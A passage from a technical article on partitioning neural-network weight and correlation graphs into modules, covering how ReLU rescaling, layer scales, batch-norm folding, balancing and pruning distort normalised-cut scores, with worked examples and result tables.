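| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| activity × gradient | 9.94% |
| gradient alone | 6.31% |
| activity × size of outgoing weights | 2.74% |
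| activity alone | 2.72% |
| communities with shuffled members | 2.91% |

Multiplying activity by the size of the outgoing weights made almost no difference, and neither score beat the shuffled communities. The test somewhat favours gradients, because it measures changes in the prediction, which the gradient estimates. Shilov and colleagues also found that the communities were sensitive to the data used to build the graph.

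### Correlation graphs

Hod and colleagues base edge strength on the neurons' activity instead of the weights. They run the network on a validation set and link two neurons by the square of their Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of their values. The square is 1 whenever one neuron's value always rises, or always falls, as the other's rises, even if the relationship isn't a straight line. They chose this measure because neural networks are not linear. They use each neuron's total before ReLU because, they argue, how far it lies below zero may carry information about whether a feature is present. For a convolutional channel, they first reduce its map to an L₁ norm.

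A correlation graph can link any two neurons, including two in the same layer or in layers far apart. In the MLPs with 1,818 neurons, it has about 1.65 million possible edges, compared with 400,000 in the weight graph. A cluster inside one layer always adds 1 to the n-cut in the weight graph, because its members share no edges, but it can add less in the correlation graph, where they can.

However, these edges measure similarity instead of dependence. Two neurons may correlate because both respond to the same pixels, without either affecting the other. Squaring the correlation also removes its sign. The totals of h₁ and h₂ above are exact opposites, so these two neurons have the strongest possible edge even though they are never active together. That would usefully keep the two halves of |x₁ − x₂| in one cluster, but it also means that neurons in the same cluster do not necessarily fire together.

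Redundant neurons also produce strong clusters in such a graph. Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised modularity more than any other training method they tried, because neurons within a cluster became near-copies of one another. They had expected dropout to reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. They also found that dividing similarities by each neuron's own variability, as a correlation does, had little effect on which neurons were grouped together.

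Shuffled copies are a poor comparison for correlation graphs. If neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Strong edges therefore tend to form triangles in any network, and shuffling the edges destroys these triangles. An untrained network run on the same data is a fairer baseline. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) built signed correlation graphs for three large language models from 1,000 text samples, keeping each unit's 20 strongest edges. They found between 6 and 87 communities per layer, and this range included a model with random weights. Finding communities in a correlation graph is therefore not enough to show that training created them.

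Golechha and colleagues propose setting the similarity between neurons to the average cosine similarity of the parameters' gradients, reasoning that weights that change together during training probably belong to the same circuit. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, but the published description doesn't specify which two vectors are compared for each pair of neurons. The resulting clusters were somewhat better separated than those from the weights, but still highly enmeshed. The method needs gradients recorded during training, which are rarely available for a network that someone else trained.

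Activity, gradient and correlation edges all make the partition depend on a dataset. If someone built a correlation graph for a digit classifier using only images of 1s and 7s, neurons that distinguish 3s from 8s might barely vary, and their edges would reflect little of what they do. The absolute-weight graph avoids this problem because it uses only the weights. Adding data doesn't reliably improve the clusters either, since Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between weight-based and correlation-based clusters in their tests of specialisation.

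## Scale differences between layers and neurons

The absolute-weight graph needs no data, but it gives a weight of 2 in the first matrix the same strength as a weight of 2 in the last. In a ReLU network, those two weights are not directly comparable, because multiplying all the first-layer weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This rescaling can still change the clusters.

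### What dividing by volume corrects

N-cut ignores a factor common to all weights, but a factor on a single matrix changes how much that matrix counts.

Take two cross-layer modules of equal volume. Let $S_j$ be the layer total of matrix $j$, and let $p_j$ be the share of that total that crosses between the modules. The edges between the modules then have a total strength of $\sum_j p_jS_j$. Each edge adds to the volume at both of its ends, so the whole graph has volume $2\sum_j S_j$ and each module has half of that. Therefore

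$$\text{n-cut}=2\,\frac{\sum_j p_jS_j}{\sum_j S_j},$$

which is twice the average crossing share, with each matrix weighted by its layer total. (For $k$ modules of equal volume, the 2 becomes $k$.)

Suppose 10 per cent of the weight in one matrix crosses between modules, and 40 per cent in another. If both matrices have the same total weight, the n-cut is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the first matrix has nine times the total weight of the second, the n-cut is 2 × 0.13 = 0.26. The modules look almost twice as well separated, although the proportions within each matrix are unchanged.

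The weighting is very uneven in the MLPs of Filan and colleagues. If the mean absolute weight is the same in all five matrices, the first, which takes the 784 pixels as input, accounts for 50 per cent of the average. The three matrices between hidden layers account for 16 per cent each. The matrix leading to the ten outputs accounts for only 0.6 per cent, so the score would barely fall even if none of its weights connected different clusters.

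### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

Layer totals would matter less if the network's function fixed them, but it doesn't. Take a hidden ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v$, and choose any positive number $c$. Multiply $w$ and $b$ by $c$, and divide $v$ by $c$. ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $c$, so the neuron's new value is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x+c\,b)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b).$$

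Each neuron that receives this value multiplies it by $v/c$, so the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel. The receiving neurons' total inputs, and everything computed after them, are unchanged.

One can do this to all hidden neurons at once. Give neuron $i$ a factor $d_i$, with $d_i=1$ for inputs and outputs. The weight from $i$ to $j$ then becomes

$$\tilde w_{ij}=\frac{d_j}{d_i}\,w_{ij}.$$

*Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (Stock, Graham and colleagues, 2019) proves, layer by layer, that rescaling multiplies each neuron's value by its own factor and leaves the outputs unchanged. Terin also checked this numerically in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026), applying 200 random rescalings to a trained network with 20 hidden neurons. The average change in the output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

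Other activation functions allow rescaling only if they share ReLU's property that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Baldi, Alexos and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Synaptic Neural Balance*, prove that the functions with this property are exactly those made of two straight half-lines meeting at the origin. These include leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs, but not tanh. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the same rescaling for ReLU networks with any wiring that gives each hidden neuron an incoming and an outgoing edge.

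*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all rescaled versions of a network its scale orbit. The orbit has one free positive scale factor per hidden neuron, so an MLP with four hidden layers of 256 neurons has 1,024 factors. The product of the weights along a path from an input to an output is the same everywhere on the orbit, because each neuron's factor multiplies the weight entering it and divides the weight leaving it, and so cancels. Individual weights do change across the orbit, and so does the absolute-weight graph, which is built from them.

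The two n-cuts above, 0.5 and 0.26, can therefore come from networks that compute the same function. If the two matrices are on either side of one hidden layer and start with equal totals, rescaling that whole layer by 3 triples one total and divides the other by 3, which gives the ratio of 9 to 1. Rescaling by 1/3 instead gives an n-cut of 0.74.

### Rescaling whole layers

In that example the modules stay where they are and only their score changes. With more layers, rescaling can replace the modules with slices.

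In the version of the running example with three weight matrices, every layer total is 8. Splitting the network into its two modules gives an n-cut of 0.5, lower than the 0.667 from splitting it at the middle matrix.

Multiplying the three matrices by 2, 1/4 and 2 rescales the first hidden layer by 2 and the second by 1/2. The network's function is unchanged if the biases of each hidden layer are multiplied by the same factor as its neurons. The layer totals become 16, 2 and 16. A quarter of the weight in each matrix still connects different modules, so the split into modules still has a normalised cut of 0.5. The middle split now has a normalised cut of 2/34 + 2/34, or about 0.118.

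Rescaling affects spectral clustering in the same way. In the original network, the eigenvectors for modules and for depth both have an eigenvalue of 0.5, so the result is already unstable. After the rescaling, the depth eigenvalue falls to 0.11 and its eigenvector comes clearly first. Multiplying the matrices by 1/2, 4 and 1/2 instead also leaves the network's function unchanged, but it raises the depth eigenvalue to 0.89, and the module eigenvector comes first.

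Uniform rescaling can multiply the layers' weights by any set of factors whose product is 1. In a network with at least three weight matrices, shrinking any matrix other than the first or last can therefore make the normalised cut of a split at that matrix arbitrarily small. Shuffled copies wouldn't reveal the problem, because splitting them at the same matrix gives the same normalised cut.

### Rescaling one neuron

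Rescaling a single neuron can move it from one module to another. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden neurons a, b and h, and outputs y₁ and y₂. The weights x₁–a, a–y₁, x₂–b and b–y₂ are all 1. The neuron h connects the two strands, with a weight of $c$ from x₁ and a weight of $1/c$ to y₂. Without biases, the outputs are

$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),$$

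whatever the value of $c$.

| | h with x₁, a, y₁ | h with x₂, b, y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 0.170 | 0.619 |
| c = 1 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| c = 1/2 | 0.619 | 0.170 |

At $c=1$ the two placements tie, and the second eigenvector is exactly 0 at h, halfway between the groups. This is reasonable, since h takes its input from one strand and sends its output to the other. At $c=2$ the weight from x₁ is four times the weight to y₂, so h is grouped with x₁, while at $c=1/2$ it is grouped with y₂. Both clusterings give a definite answer, but which answer they give depends only on the units in which h is measured.

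### How uneven trained networks are

The best argument for using raw weights is that training doesn't choose randomly among the rescalings that leave a network's function unchanged. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) trained a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs. With small initial weights and small steps, the ratio between the weight matrices' sums of squared weights came close to 1.

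Weight decay has a similar effect on single neurons. It penalises the sum of squared weights (L₂ regularisation), and for a given function that sum is lowest when each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal L₂ norms. Baldi and colleagues say that proper training with the penalty ends approximately in this balance. They find that gradient descent on the error alone generally doesn't, even when the weights start balanced.

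Layers can still differ in total absolute weight when their squared weights are balanced. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) sums the balance condition over a layer and finds that, without biases, all matrices have the same sum of squares. If the weights of each matrix follow a normal distribution centred on zero, each layer's total absolute weight is then proportional to the square root of its number of weights. In the network with 1,000 inputs, the totals are in the ratio 10 to 3.2 to 1.

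Balancing the absolute values of the weights would equalise layer totals, but ordinary training doesn't maintain this balance. *Weight-Balancing Fixes and Flows for Deep Learning* (Saul, 2023) derives training dynamics that keep a network balanced for a chosen penalty while the loss falls. These dynamics reduce to ordinary gradient flow only for the L₂ norm.

A neuron's scale may carry information about how training went. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling a neuron changes how fast the directions of its incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other. This information could interest someone who studies training, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know what the finished network computes.

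Scale differences between layers and neurons make it harder to compare training methods by their n-cut scores. Filan and colleagues found an average n-cut of 10.02 for unpruned MLPs trained on MNIST without regularisation and 9.64 for those trained with L₂ regularisation. L₂ regularisation changes the scales of neurons and layers as well as the pattern of weights, and the published scores don't separate the two effects.

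### Dividing each matrix by one number

The simplest remedy is to divide each matrix by its layer total, which makes all totals equal. In the three-matrix example, this undoes the factors 2, 1/4 and 2 and returns the normalised cut of the middle split to 0.667. The division stops the scale of a matrix from determining where slices fall, but it doesn't prevent slices, because in deeper networks with equal totals they can still have a lower normalised cut than modules.

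Dividing by layer totals also doesn't remove scale differences between single neurons. In the example with h, the layer totals at $c=2$ are 4 and 2.5. After division, the normalised cut is 0.21 if h is grouped with x₁ and 0.51 if it is grouped with y₂. At $c=1/2$ the two values swap, so the better grouping still depends on $c$.

Dividing by the largest absolute weight in each matrix has the same limitation and is more sensitive to outliers. If one weight in a matrix is ten times as large as any other, the others end up a tenth of the size they would be without it, so cutting the matrix's edges adds little to the normalised cut. Dividing by the matrix's norm reduces this sensitivity but still doesn't fix the position of h.

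Methods that study the topology of weight graphs use a similar-looking division, which *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) and the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describe as dividing by the largest weight in the whole network. This scales every edge by the same factor, so it leaves n-cut unchanged. *Neural Persistence*, which introduced the division, avoids the problem of different layer scales by analysing each layer separately and averaging the results, but this isn't possible when partitioning the whole network.

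### Folding in batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, used in many convolutional networks, is a further source of arbitrary scale. It takes each channel's total, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights by 10 also multiplies $\sigma$ by 10, so the channel's output stays almost the same and the next layer's weights don't need to change. The raw weights before a batch normalisation are therefore a poor measure of how strongly the channels affect one another.

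Once training is over, the network uses stored averages for the mean and $\sigma$, so the whole step is a fixed multiplication and a fixed shift. One can fold the multiplication into the weights:

$$w'=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\,w,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The shift goes into the bias, which the graph ignores. Hod and colleagues build their weight graphs with this formula. Filan and colleagues describe the same step without $\varepsilon$, which makes a difference only for channels whose totals hardly vary. For those channels, leaving it out can make the edges extremely strong.

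Folding gives the weights that actually act in the trained network, so it should come before any other conversion. It doesn't remove the freedom to rescale, because multiplying a channel's $\gamma$ and learned constant by $c$ and dividing the next layer's weights by $c$ still leaves the function unchanged. (Layer normalisation in transformers recomputes its scale for every input, so no constant can replace it.)

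### Fixing the incoming norm

When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be clusterable, they added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian to the training objective as a penalty. They recognised that training could lower these eigenvalues just by rescaling neurons, which they note does not make a network more modular in any real sense. In the three-matrix example, rescaling lowers the second eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.11.

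To prevent this, they put the network into a standard form after every training step. Their Algorithm 2 goes through the hidden layers from first to last and treats each neuron as follows.

1. Compute $x$, the square root of the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights and squared bias.
2. Multiply the incoming weights and the bias by $\sqrt2/x$, so that their norm becomes $\sqrt2$.
3. Multiply the outgoing weights by $x/\sqrt2$, so that the function stays the same.

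The choice of $\sqrt2$ is meant to keep the benefits of He initialisation, a common way of setting the starting weights of ReLU networks. If $x$ is 0, the neuron always outputs zero. In that case, the algorithm skips the second step, and the third step sets the neuron's outgoing weights to zero.

Every network on the same orbit ends up in the same form, so the clusters no longer depend on arbitrary rescaling. But the form itself still affects the clusters. The algorithm moves each layer's surplus scale into the next layer, and whatever is left ends up in the last matrix. With zero biases, the three-matrix example ends up with layer totals of 3.6, 3.6 and 40. The modules still have a normalised cut of 0.5, while the middle split now has one of about 0.376, so minimising normalised cut favours slices in this form too. In the other example, h always joins x₁, with a normalised cut of 0.23 against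 0.45 for the alternative, because the algorithm makes the weights into the hidden neurons twice as large as those out of them.

The size of the outputs also affects the partition. Multiplying both outputs by 4 doesn't change which one is larger, but it scales only the last matrix, and this moves h to y₂'s group.

Filan and colleagues describe this normalisation only as part of training with the penalty. They define their graph using the absolute values of the unnormalised weights, so their other n-cuts include whatever scales training produced. This matters for their test of the penalty, in which they trained MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, ten with the penalty and ten without.

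| | n-cut | shuffled copies | networks below all 50 copies | test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| penalty, unpruned | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

N-cut was lower with the penalty in both comparisons. Some of that difference could come from the normalisation, since the paper describes applying it only to the networks with the penalty. Normalising the other ten networks before measuring their n-cut would settle the question without affecting their accuracy.

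Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, also scale each neuron's incoming weights to a norm of 1, but they don't rescale its outgoing weights to compensate. They cluster one layer at a time, taking the absolute values of the scaled weights and linking two neurons by the cosine similarity of these values. This removes each neuron's own scale but not the scales of the neurons that feed it.

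Suppose two neurons in the second hidden layer have incoming weights of (1, 1) and (1, 0) from the same two senders. Their similarity is 0.71. Multiplying the second sender's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 to compensate changes the weights to (1, 0.1) and (1, 0), which raises the similarity to 0.995. Clusters for the first hidden layer don't have this problem, because the inputs can't be rescaled without changing the function. Algorithm 2 avoids it in every layer by passing each sender's surplus scale forward before normalising the next layer.

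### Balancing incoming and outgoing weights

A more even-handed method gives neither side of a neuron priority. Stock and colleagues multiply the incoming weights of each hidden neuron by

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{\|\text{outgoing weights}\|_p}{\|\text{incoming weights}\|_p}}$$

and divide the outgoing weights by the same number. Here $\|\cdot\|_p$ is the $p$-norm, which is the L₁ norm for $p=1$ and the L₂ norm for $p=2$. Both sides of the neuron then have the same norm. Balancing the next layer upsets this one again, so the method repeats the whole pass.

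In the version of the three-matrix example with totals of 16, 2 and 16, balancing with $p=1$ changes the totals to 5.7, 9.5 and 9.5 after one pass and 7.3, 8.4 and 8.4 after two, and they eventually settle at 8, 8 and 8. Stock and colleagues prove that for any positive $p$ the process converges to a single set of weights, which has the smallest sum of $|w|^p$ among all rescaled versions of the network. Baldi and colleagues prove that balancing the neurons in random order leads to the same weights.

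For the absolute-weight graph, the natural choice is $p=1$, which gives every hidden neuron equal incoming and outgoing totals. Summing these over each hidden layer shows that neighbouring matrices have equal totals, so all the matrices do. Balancing therefore equalises the layer totals, as dividing by them does, and also fixes the scale of each neuron. It returns the example with h to $c=1$, where the two placements tie.

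Balancing also makes n-cut independent of the size of the outputs. Multiplying all outputs of a three-matrix network by 8 doubles every weight in the balanced graph, and a common factor doesn't change n-cut. The same holds for measuring all the pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

| Scaling of the weights | Middle split, three-matrix example (modules: 0.5) | Group that h joins |
|---|---|---|
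| none | 0.667 or 0.118, among others | depends on c |
| divide each matrix by its total | 0.667 | depends on c |
| divide each matrix by its largest weight | 0.667 | depends on c |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.376 | x₁ |
| balancing, p = 1 | 0.667 | tie |

Balancing still requires a choice of $p$, and different values give different graphs. For example, a neuron with one incoming weight of 4 and sixteen outgoing weights of 1 has an incoming norm of 4 for any $p$. Its outgoing norm is 16 for $p=1$, which gives the neuron a factor of 2, and 4 for $p=2$, which leaves its weights unchanged. The network's function doesn't determine which $p$ is right, but matching $p$ to the power used for the edge strengths at least makes the layer totals equal in the graph being cut.

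Giving every weight matrix the same total also turns the output neurons into hubs when a network has few of them. In the MLPs of Filan and colleagues, the last matrix has 2,560 weights and the first has 200,704, so equal totals make the average weight in the last matrix 78 times as large as in the first. An output neuron then has about 13 times the average degree of a neuron in the middle hidden layers, whereas with equal mean weights it has half. Clusters may therefore form more readily around the outputs. Whether this is a distortion depends on whether the 2,560 weights into the output layer should count as much in total as the 200,704 weights from the input pixels.

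The method requires each hidden neuron to have at least one incoming and one outgoing weight, so in a pruned network one first has to remove neurons that affect nothing and turn those with constant values into biases. For convolutional networks, the method can treat each channel as a neuron. It also works with max pooling, because the largest value in a region scales with the channel. The calculation should include the input weights and the fully connected layers even if the graph leaves them out, because otherwise the channels at the edge of the graph keep an arbitrary scale.

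Residual connections are harder to handle. Stock and colleagues cover only those that pass through learned weights. A connection that adds a channel unchanged has no weight to absorb a scaling factor.

### Edge strengths that rescaling can't change

An alternative to fixing the scale is to define edges that do not depend on it. The correlation graphs of Hod and colleagues have this property because rescaling multiplies a neuron's total by a positive number, which leaves the rank order of its values unchanged.

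In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) studied small networks that steer an agent through a grid world. When they applied a standard community-detection method to the absolute weights, the resulting groups spanned too few layers. They attribute this to the layered wiring and the many connections of the input features, though uneven weight totals across layers could produce the same problem. To correct it, they merge neighbouring groups if doing so raises the sum of two scores. The first is the share of absolute weight that stays inside a module, which rescaling can change. The second compares the groups with clusters based on correlations between neurons, which rescaling doesn't change.

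The gradient-weighted edges from the previous section, $|a_i\,w_{ij}\,\partial y/\partial z_j|$, are also immune. Rescale every hidden neuron by its own factor, as before.

- The sender's value $a_i$ becomes $d_i\,a_i$.
- The weight $w_{ij}$ becomes $(d_j/d_i)\,w_{ij}$.
- The receiver's total becomes $d_j\,z_j$, so a change of one unit in it now has only $1/d_j$ of its former effect on the output. The gradient becomes $(1/d_j)\,\partial y/\partial z_j$.

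Multiplying the three gives

$$d_i\,a_i\cdot\frac{d_j}{d_i}\,w_{ij}\cdot\frac1{d_j}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}=a_i\,w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j},$$

so the edge strength is exactly the same on every input, and so is its average over a dataset. Stock and colleagues derive the same rules for the gradients of the training loss, so the result also holds with the loss in place of $y$.

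All three factors are needed to remove the dependence on neuron scale. The weight alone keeps the factor $d_j/d_i$, and activity times weight keeps $d_j$, so a graph built from activity times weight depends on the scale of each receiving neuron.

In the example with h, let the output of interest be y₁ + y₂ and both inputs be 1. All six edges then have a strength of 1 for every value of $c$, and the two placements of h tie with a normalised cut of 0.343. If x₂ is 3 instead, the edges through b become three times as strong, and h joins x₁ because that gives a cut of 0.22 rather than 0.27. If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, h joins y₂, with a cut of 0.43 rather than 0.57. The placement of h no longer depends on how the weights are scaled, but it does depend on the chosen inputs.

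## Pruning before cutting: sparser graphs, lower cuts and tiny clusters

Most edges in the weight graph of a trained MLP are weak, whatever formula sets their strengths. Removing them makes the graph easier to draw and quicker to cluster, but it also lowers the n-cut, even in a network that has learned nothing.

### Pruning the network or thinning its graph

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually in stages, with further training in between so that the remaining weights can adjust. This produces a different network, which the weight graph represents exactly. Thresholding deletes weak edges from the graph but leaves the network unchanged, so the graph describes an approximation of the network, and that approximation may not work at all.

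The difference matters when many small weights act together. The earlier neuron has one hundred incoming weights of 0.1 and one of 3. A threshold of 0.5 deletes the hundred weak edges and keeps the strong one, even though the hundred together can change the neuron's total by more than the strong one can.

A direct check is to set the same weights to zero in a copy of the network and measure its accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 per cent of the weights of a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, without retraining it. Accuracy fell most in the American alligator class, from 92 to 48 per cent. A graph thresholded at that level would leave out weights that the model needs. After two rounds of retraining on the full dataset, a model pruned to the same level reached 80.4 per cent accuracy over all classes, compared with 83.7 per cent for the original.

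Thresholding is easier to defend when the small entries are mostly noise. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) introduces a language model whose table of neuron-to-neuron connections is the product of two much thinner matrices. Such a product can generally only approximate a large table, and the errors across all entries roughly follow a bell curve. Real connections should therefore appear as positive entries much larger than the typical error.

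In one part of the model, with 8,192 neurons and 67 million entries, that happened at a threshold of about 1.2, which kept 46,820 edges, or 0.07 per cent. The paper measures modularity instead of n-cut. Modularity was high at this threshold, peaked at about 1.0, and stayed almost constant down to thresholds that kept more than a million edges. Over the same range, the modularity of random graphs and random products of thin matrices quickly dropped to zero. Varying the threshold like this is good practice, because clusters that appear at only one setting are probably produced by that setting. Keeping only positive entries can miss inhibitory connections, though. In every model studied, one encoder part in four had no large positive entries of this kind and seemed to hold inhibitory connections.

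### Which edges to keep

All layers of that model share the same matrices, so one threshold can work for all of them. In an ordinary layered network, a single threshold fails when the layers differ in scale. The three-matrix example has weights of 3 and 1 in every matrix, and a threshold of 1.5 leaves only the two strands. Rescaling the matrices by 2, 1/4 and 2, as before, doesn't change what the network computes, but the weights become 6 and 2 in the outer matrices and 0.75 and 0.25 in the middle one. A threshold of 1 then deletes the whole middle matrix and nothing else, which splits the graph into two slices with an n-cut of 0.

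Networks can have this problem before training starts. Glorot initialisation, a common scheme, draws starting weights uniformly from a range that is narrower for wider layers. With the layer widths used by Filan and colleagues, the largest possible starting weight is 0.076 between the pixels and the first hidden layer, 0.108 between hidden layers and 0.150 between the last hidden layer and the output. Keeping only the largest tenth of all weights requires a threshold of about 0.087, which is higher than any weight from a pixel, so every pixel drops out of the graph. Training changes the sizes of the weights, but they still differ between layers.

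Setting a separate threshold for each matrix so that each loses the same share of its weights avoids emptying whole layers, but single neurons can still lose their connections. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 may cause pruning to keep all its inputs and remove all its outputs.

Keeping a fixed number of incoming edges per neuron, say the 20 strongest, leaves no receiving neuron isolated. Fernando and Guitchounts thinned their correlation graphs in a similar way. But a fixed number treats all neurons as if they had the same number of important inputs. A neuron with 3 strong weights keeps 17 weak ones, while a neuron with 60 strong weights loses 40 of them.

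Wanda, one of the two pruning methods that Zhang uses, also compares the weights into one receiving neuron at a time. It ranks them by

$$s_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\,\lVert a_i\rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert a_i\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the sender's squared values over a small dataset, and removes the lowest-scoring share for each receiver. A weight of 3 from a sender whose values are around 0.1 then ranks below a weight of 0.5 from a sender whose values are around 2.

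In a ReLU network, rescaling does not affect this choice. The factor applied to a sender's values is cancelled by the inverse factor in its outgoing weights, and the receiver's factor multiplies all of that receiver's scores equally, which preserves their ranking. If the surviving edges use absolute weights as their strengths, those strengths still depend on the scale.

| Rule | Does rescaling a layer change the edges kept? | Does rescaling one neuron? | Main risk |
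|---|---|---|---|
| one global threshold | yes | yes | empties whole matrices |
| one threshold per matrix | no | yes | cuts off neurons with small weights |
| fixed number of incoming edges | no | yes | keeps noise, drops real inputs |
| Wanda | no | no | quiet senders lose all their outputs |

### How much of the drop comes from sparsity

Filan and colleagues pruned the network itself. They trained their MLPs for 20 passes through the data, then for 20 more while raising the share of zero weights from 50 to 90 per cent. Pruning didn't reduce accuracy on MNIST. The table gives averages over five networks for each kind of regularisation.

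| Regularisation | Unpruned: trained | Unpruned: shuffled | Pruned: trained | Pruned: shuffled | Pruned networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L₁ | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L₂ | 9.64 | 9.39 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

For networks trained without regularisation, pruning lowered the n-cut by 1.14, and it lowered the n-cut of their shuffled copies by 0.98. The copies have their weights in random positions, so about 86 per cent of the drop does not depend on learned structure. The gap in n-cut between the networks and their copies still more than doubled, from 0.14 to 0.30.

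The copies' n-cut falls because a sparse graph has more chance variation for the algorithm to exploit. In a full matrix of equal weights, every neuron has the same connection to every group. At 90 per cent sparsity, a neuron with 256 possible inputs keeps about 26. If the 256 sending neurons form 12 equal groups, the receiving neuron has about two edges to each group on average, but usually four or more to at least one. Spectral clustering can put the neuron in that group and avoid cutting those edges.

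The clearest evidence that pruning itself lowers n-cut comes from networks with nothing to learn. Filan and colleagues trained 20 MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, and accuracy stayed at about 10 per cent, which is chance. In the ten networks trained without dropout, pruning lowered the average n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34, and the shuffled copies averaged 9.33. None of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies.

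The networks without dropout memorised every label when trained for longer on a smaller dataset of 3,000 random images. Their pruned n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for the copies, and each of the ten networks scored below all of its copies. Structure beyond sparsity thus appeared together with learning. But the gap was larger than for MNIST, even though random labels have no natural parts that a network could handle separately. A gap is therefore not evidence that the clusters match parts of a task.

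After pruning, trained networks don't always have a lower n-cut than copies with their weights shuffled. In small convolutional networks trained on MNIST without regularisation, pruning lowered the n-cut of the trained networks from 10.69 to 10.46 and that of their shuffled copies from 10.67 to 10.03. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also reports that, of ten pruned MLPs trained without dropout on downsized greyscale CIFAR-10 images, five each had a higher n-cut than all 320 of their shuffled copies.

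### Where the weights are and how large they are

A pruned graph could be more clusterable because of which weights were removed, or because the surviving weights are larger within groups than between them. To separate these explanations, Filan and colleagues made another set of copies, shuffling only the non-zero weights in each matrix among their existing positions. This preserves the pruning pattern but scrambles the arrangement of strengths.

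In the plotted pruned MLPs, shuffled copies that kept the pattern of nonzero weights had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled copies, and the trained networks had lower n-cuts than both. So the pattern and the strengths of the weights both contributed to the trained networks' low n-cuts. With dropout, the copies that kept the pattern had far lower n-cuts than the fully shuffled ones.

Zhang repeated the comparison in a much larger model, a vision transformer called DeiT-III. Each of its 12 blocks contains an MLP with 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs. Zhang divided each MLP's absolute-weight graph into 12 clusters, counting inputs and outputs as separate nodes, and compared the graph with 20 copies of each kind. The gap below is the copies' average n-cut minus the real graph's n-cut, averaged over the blocks. All the models, including the unpruned one, had the same retraining.

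| Weights removed by Wanda | Gap below fully shuffled copies | Gap below pattern-keeping copies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.27 | – |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 0.48 |

The original model also had a gap of 0.27 before retraining, so retraining alone did not change the gap. Up to 70 per cent sparsity, the gap below the pattern-keeping copies hardly changed, while the gap below the fully shuffled copies doubled. The increase therefore came from which weights Wanda removed, not from the sizes of those it kept. The sizes began to add to it only at higher sparsity.

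A pattern of weights can lower the n-cut without forming modules. Wanda removes many outgoing weights from neurons with low activity, which leaves some neurons with very few edges, while a full shuffle spreads the edges more evenly. Comparing the pruned network with copies that keep each neuron's number of edges but change which neurons they connect would show how much of the gap in n-cut between the pruned and shuffled networks comes from this unevenness.

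Cluster sizes are another reason for caution. Clusters with fewer than 1 per cent of a block's nodes made up 20 per cent of all clusters in the original model, 41 per cent at 70 per cent sparsity and 40 per cent at 90 per cent. Together they never held more than 1.5 per cent of the nodes, or about 69 of 4,608. Since n-cut counts every cluster equally, about five of the 12 terms in a pruned block's score come from clusters that together hold only a few dozen neurons. Comparing only clusters above a minimum size would show how pruning affected the larger ones.

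### Detached scraps and heavy tails

A cluster that no edge leaves adds 0 to the n-cut, however small it is. Suppose a graph without structure has two detached groups of three neurons each, and is partitioned into 12 clusters. Each group can be its own cluster, which leaves ten clusters to divide the main body, so the n-cut is about 9 instead of 11. With eleven detached groups, the n-cut can be 0 while the main body remains undivided.

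Scraps that hang on by one edge are almost as cheap to cut off. Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, study graphs whose edges all have strength 1. They define a dangling set as $g$ nodes that form a tree and have a single edge to the rest of the graph. The tree has $g-1$ internal edges, so the set's volume is $2(g-1)+1$ and it adds

$$\frac{1}{2g-1}$$

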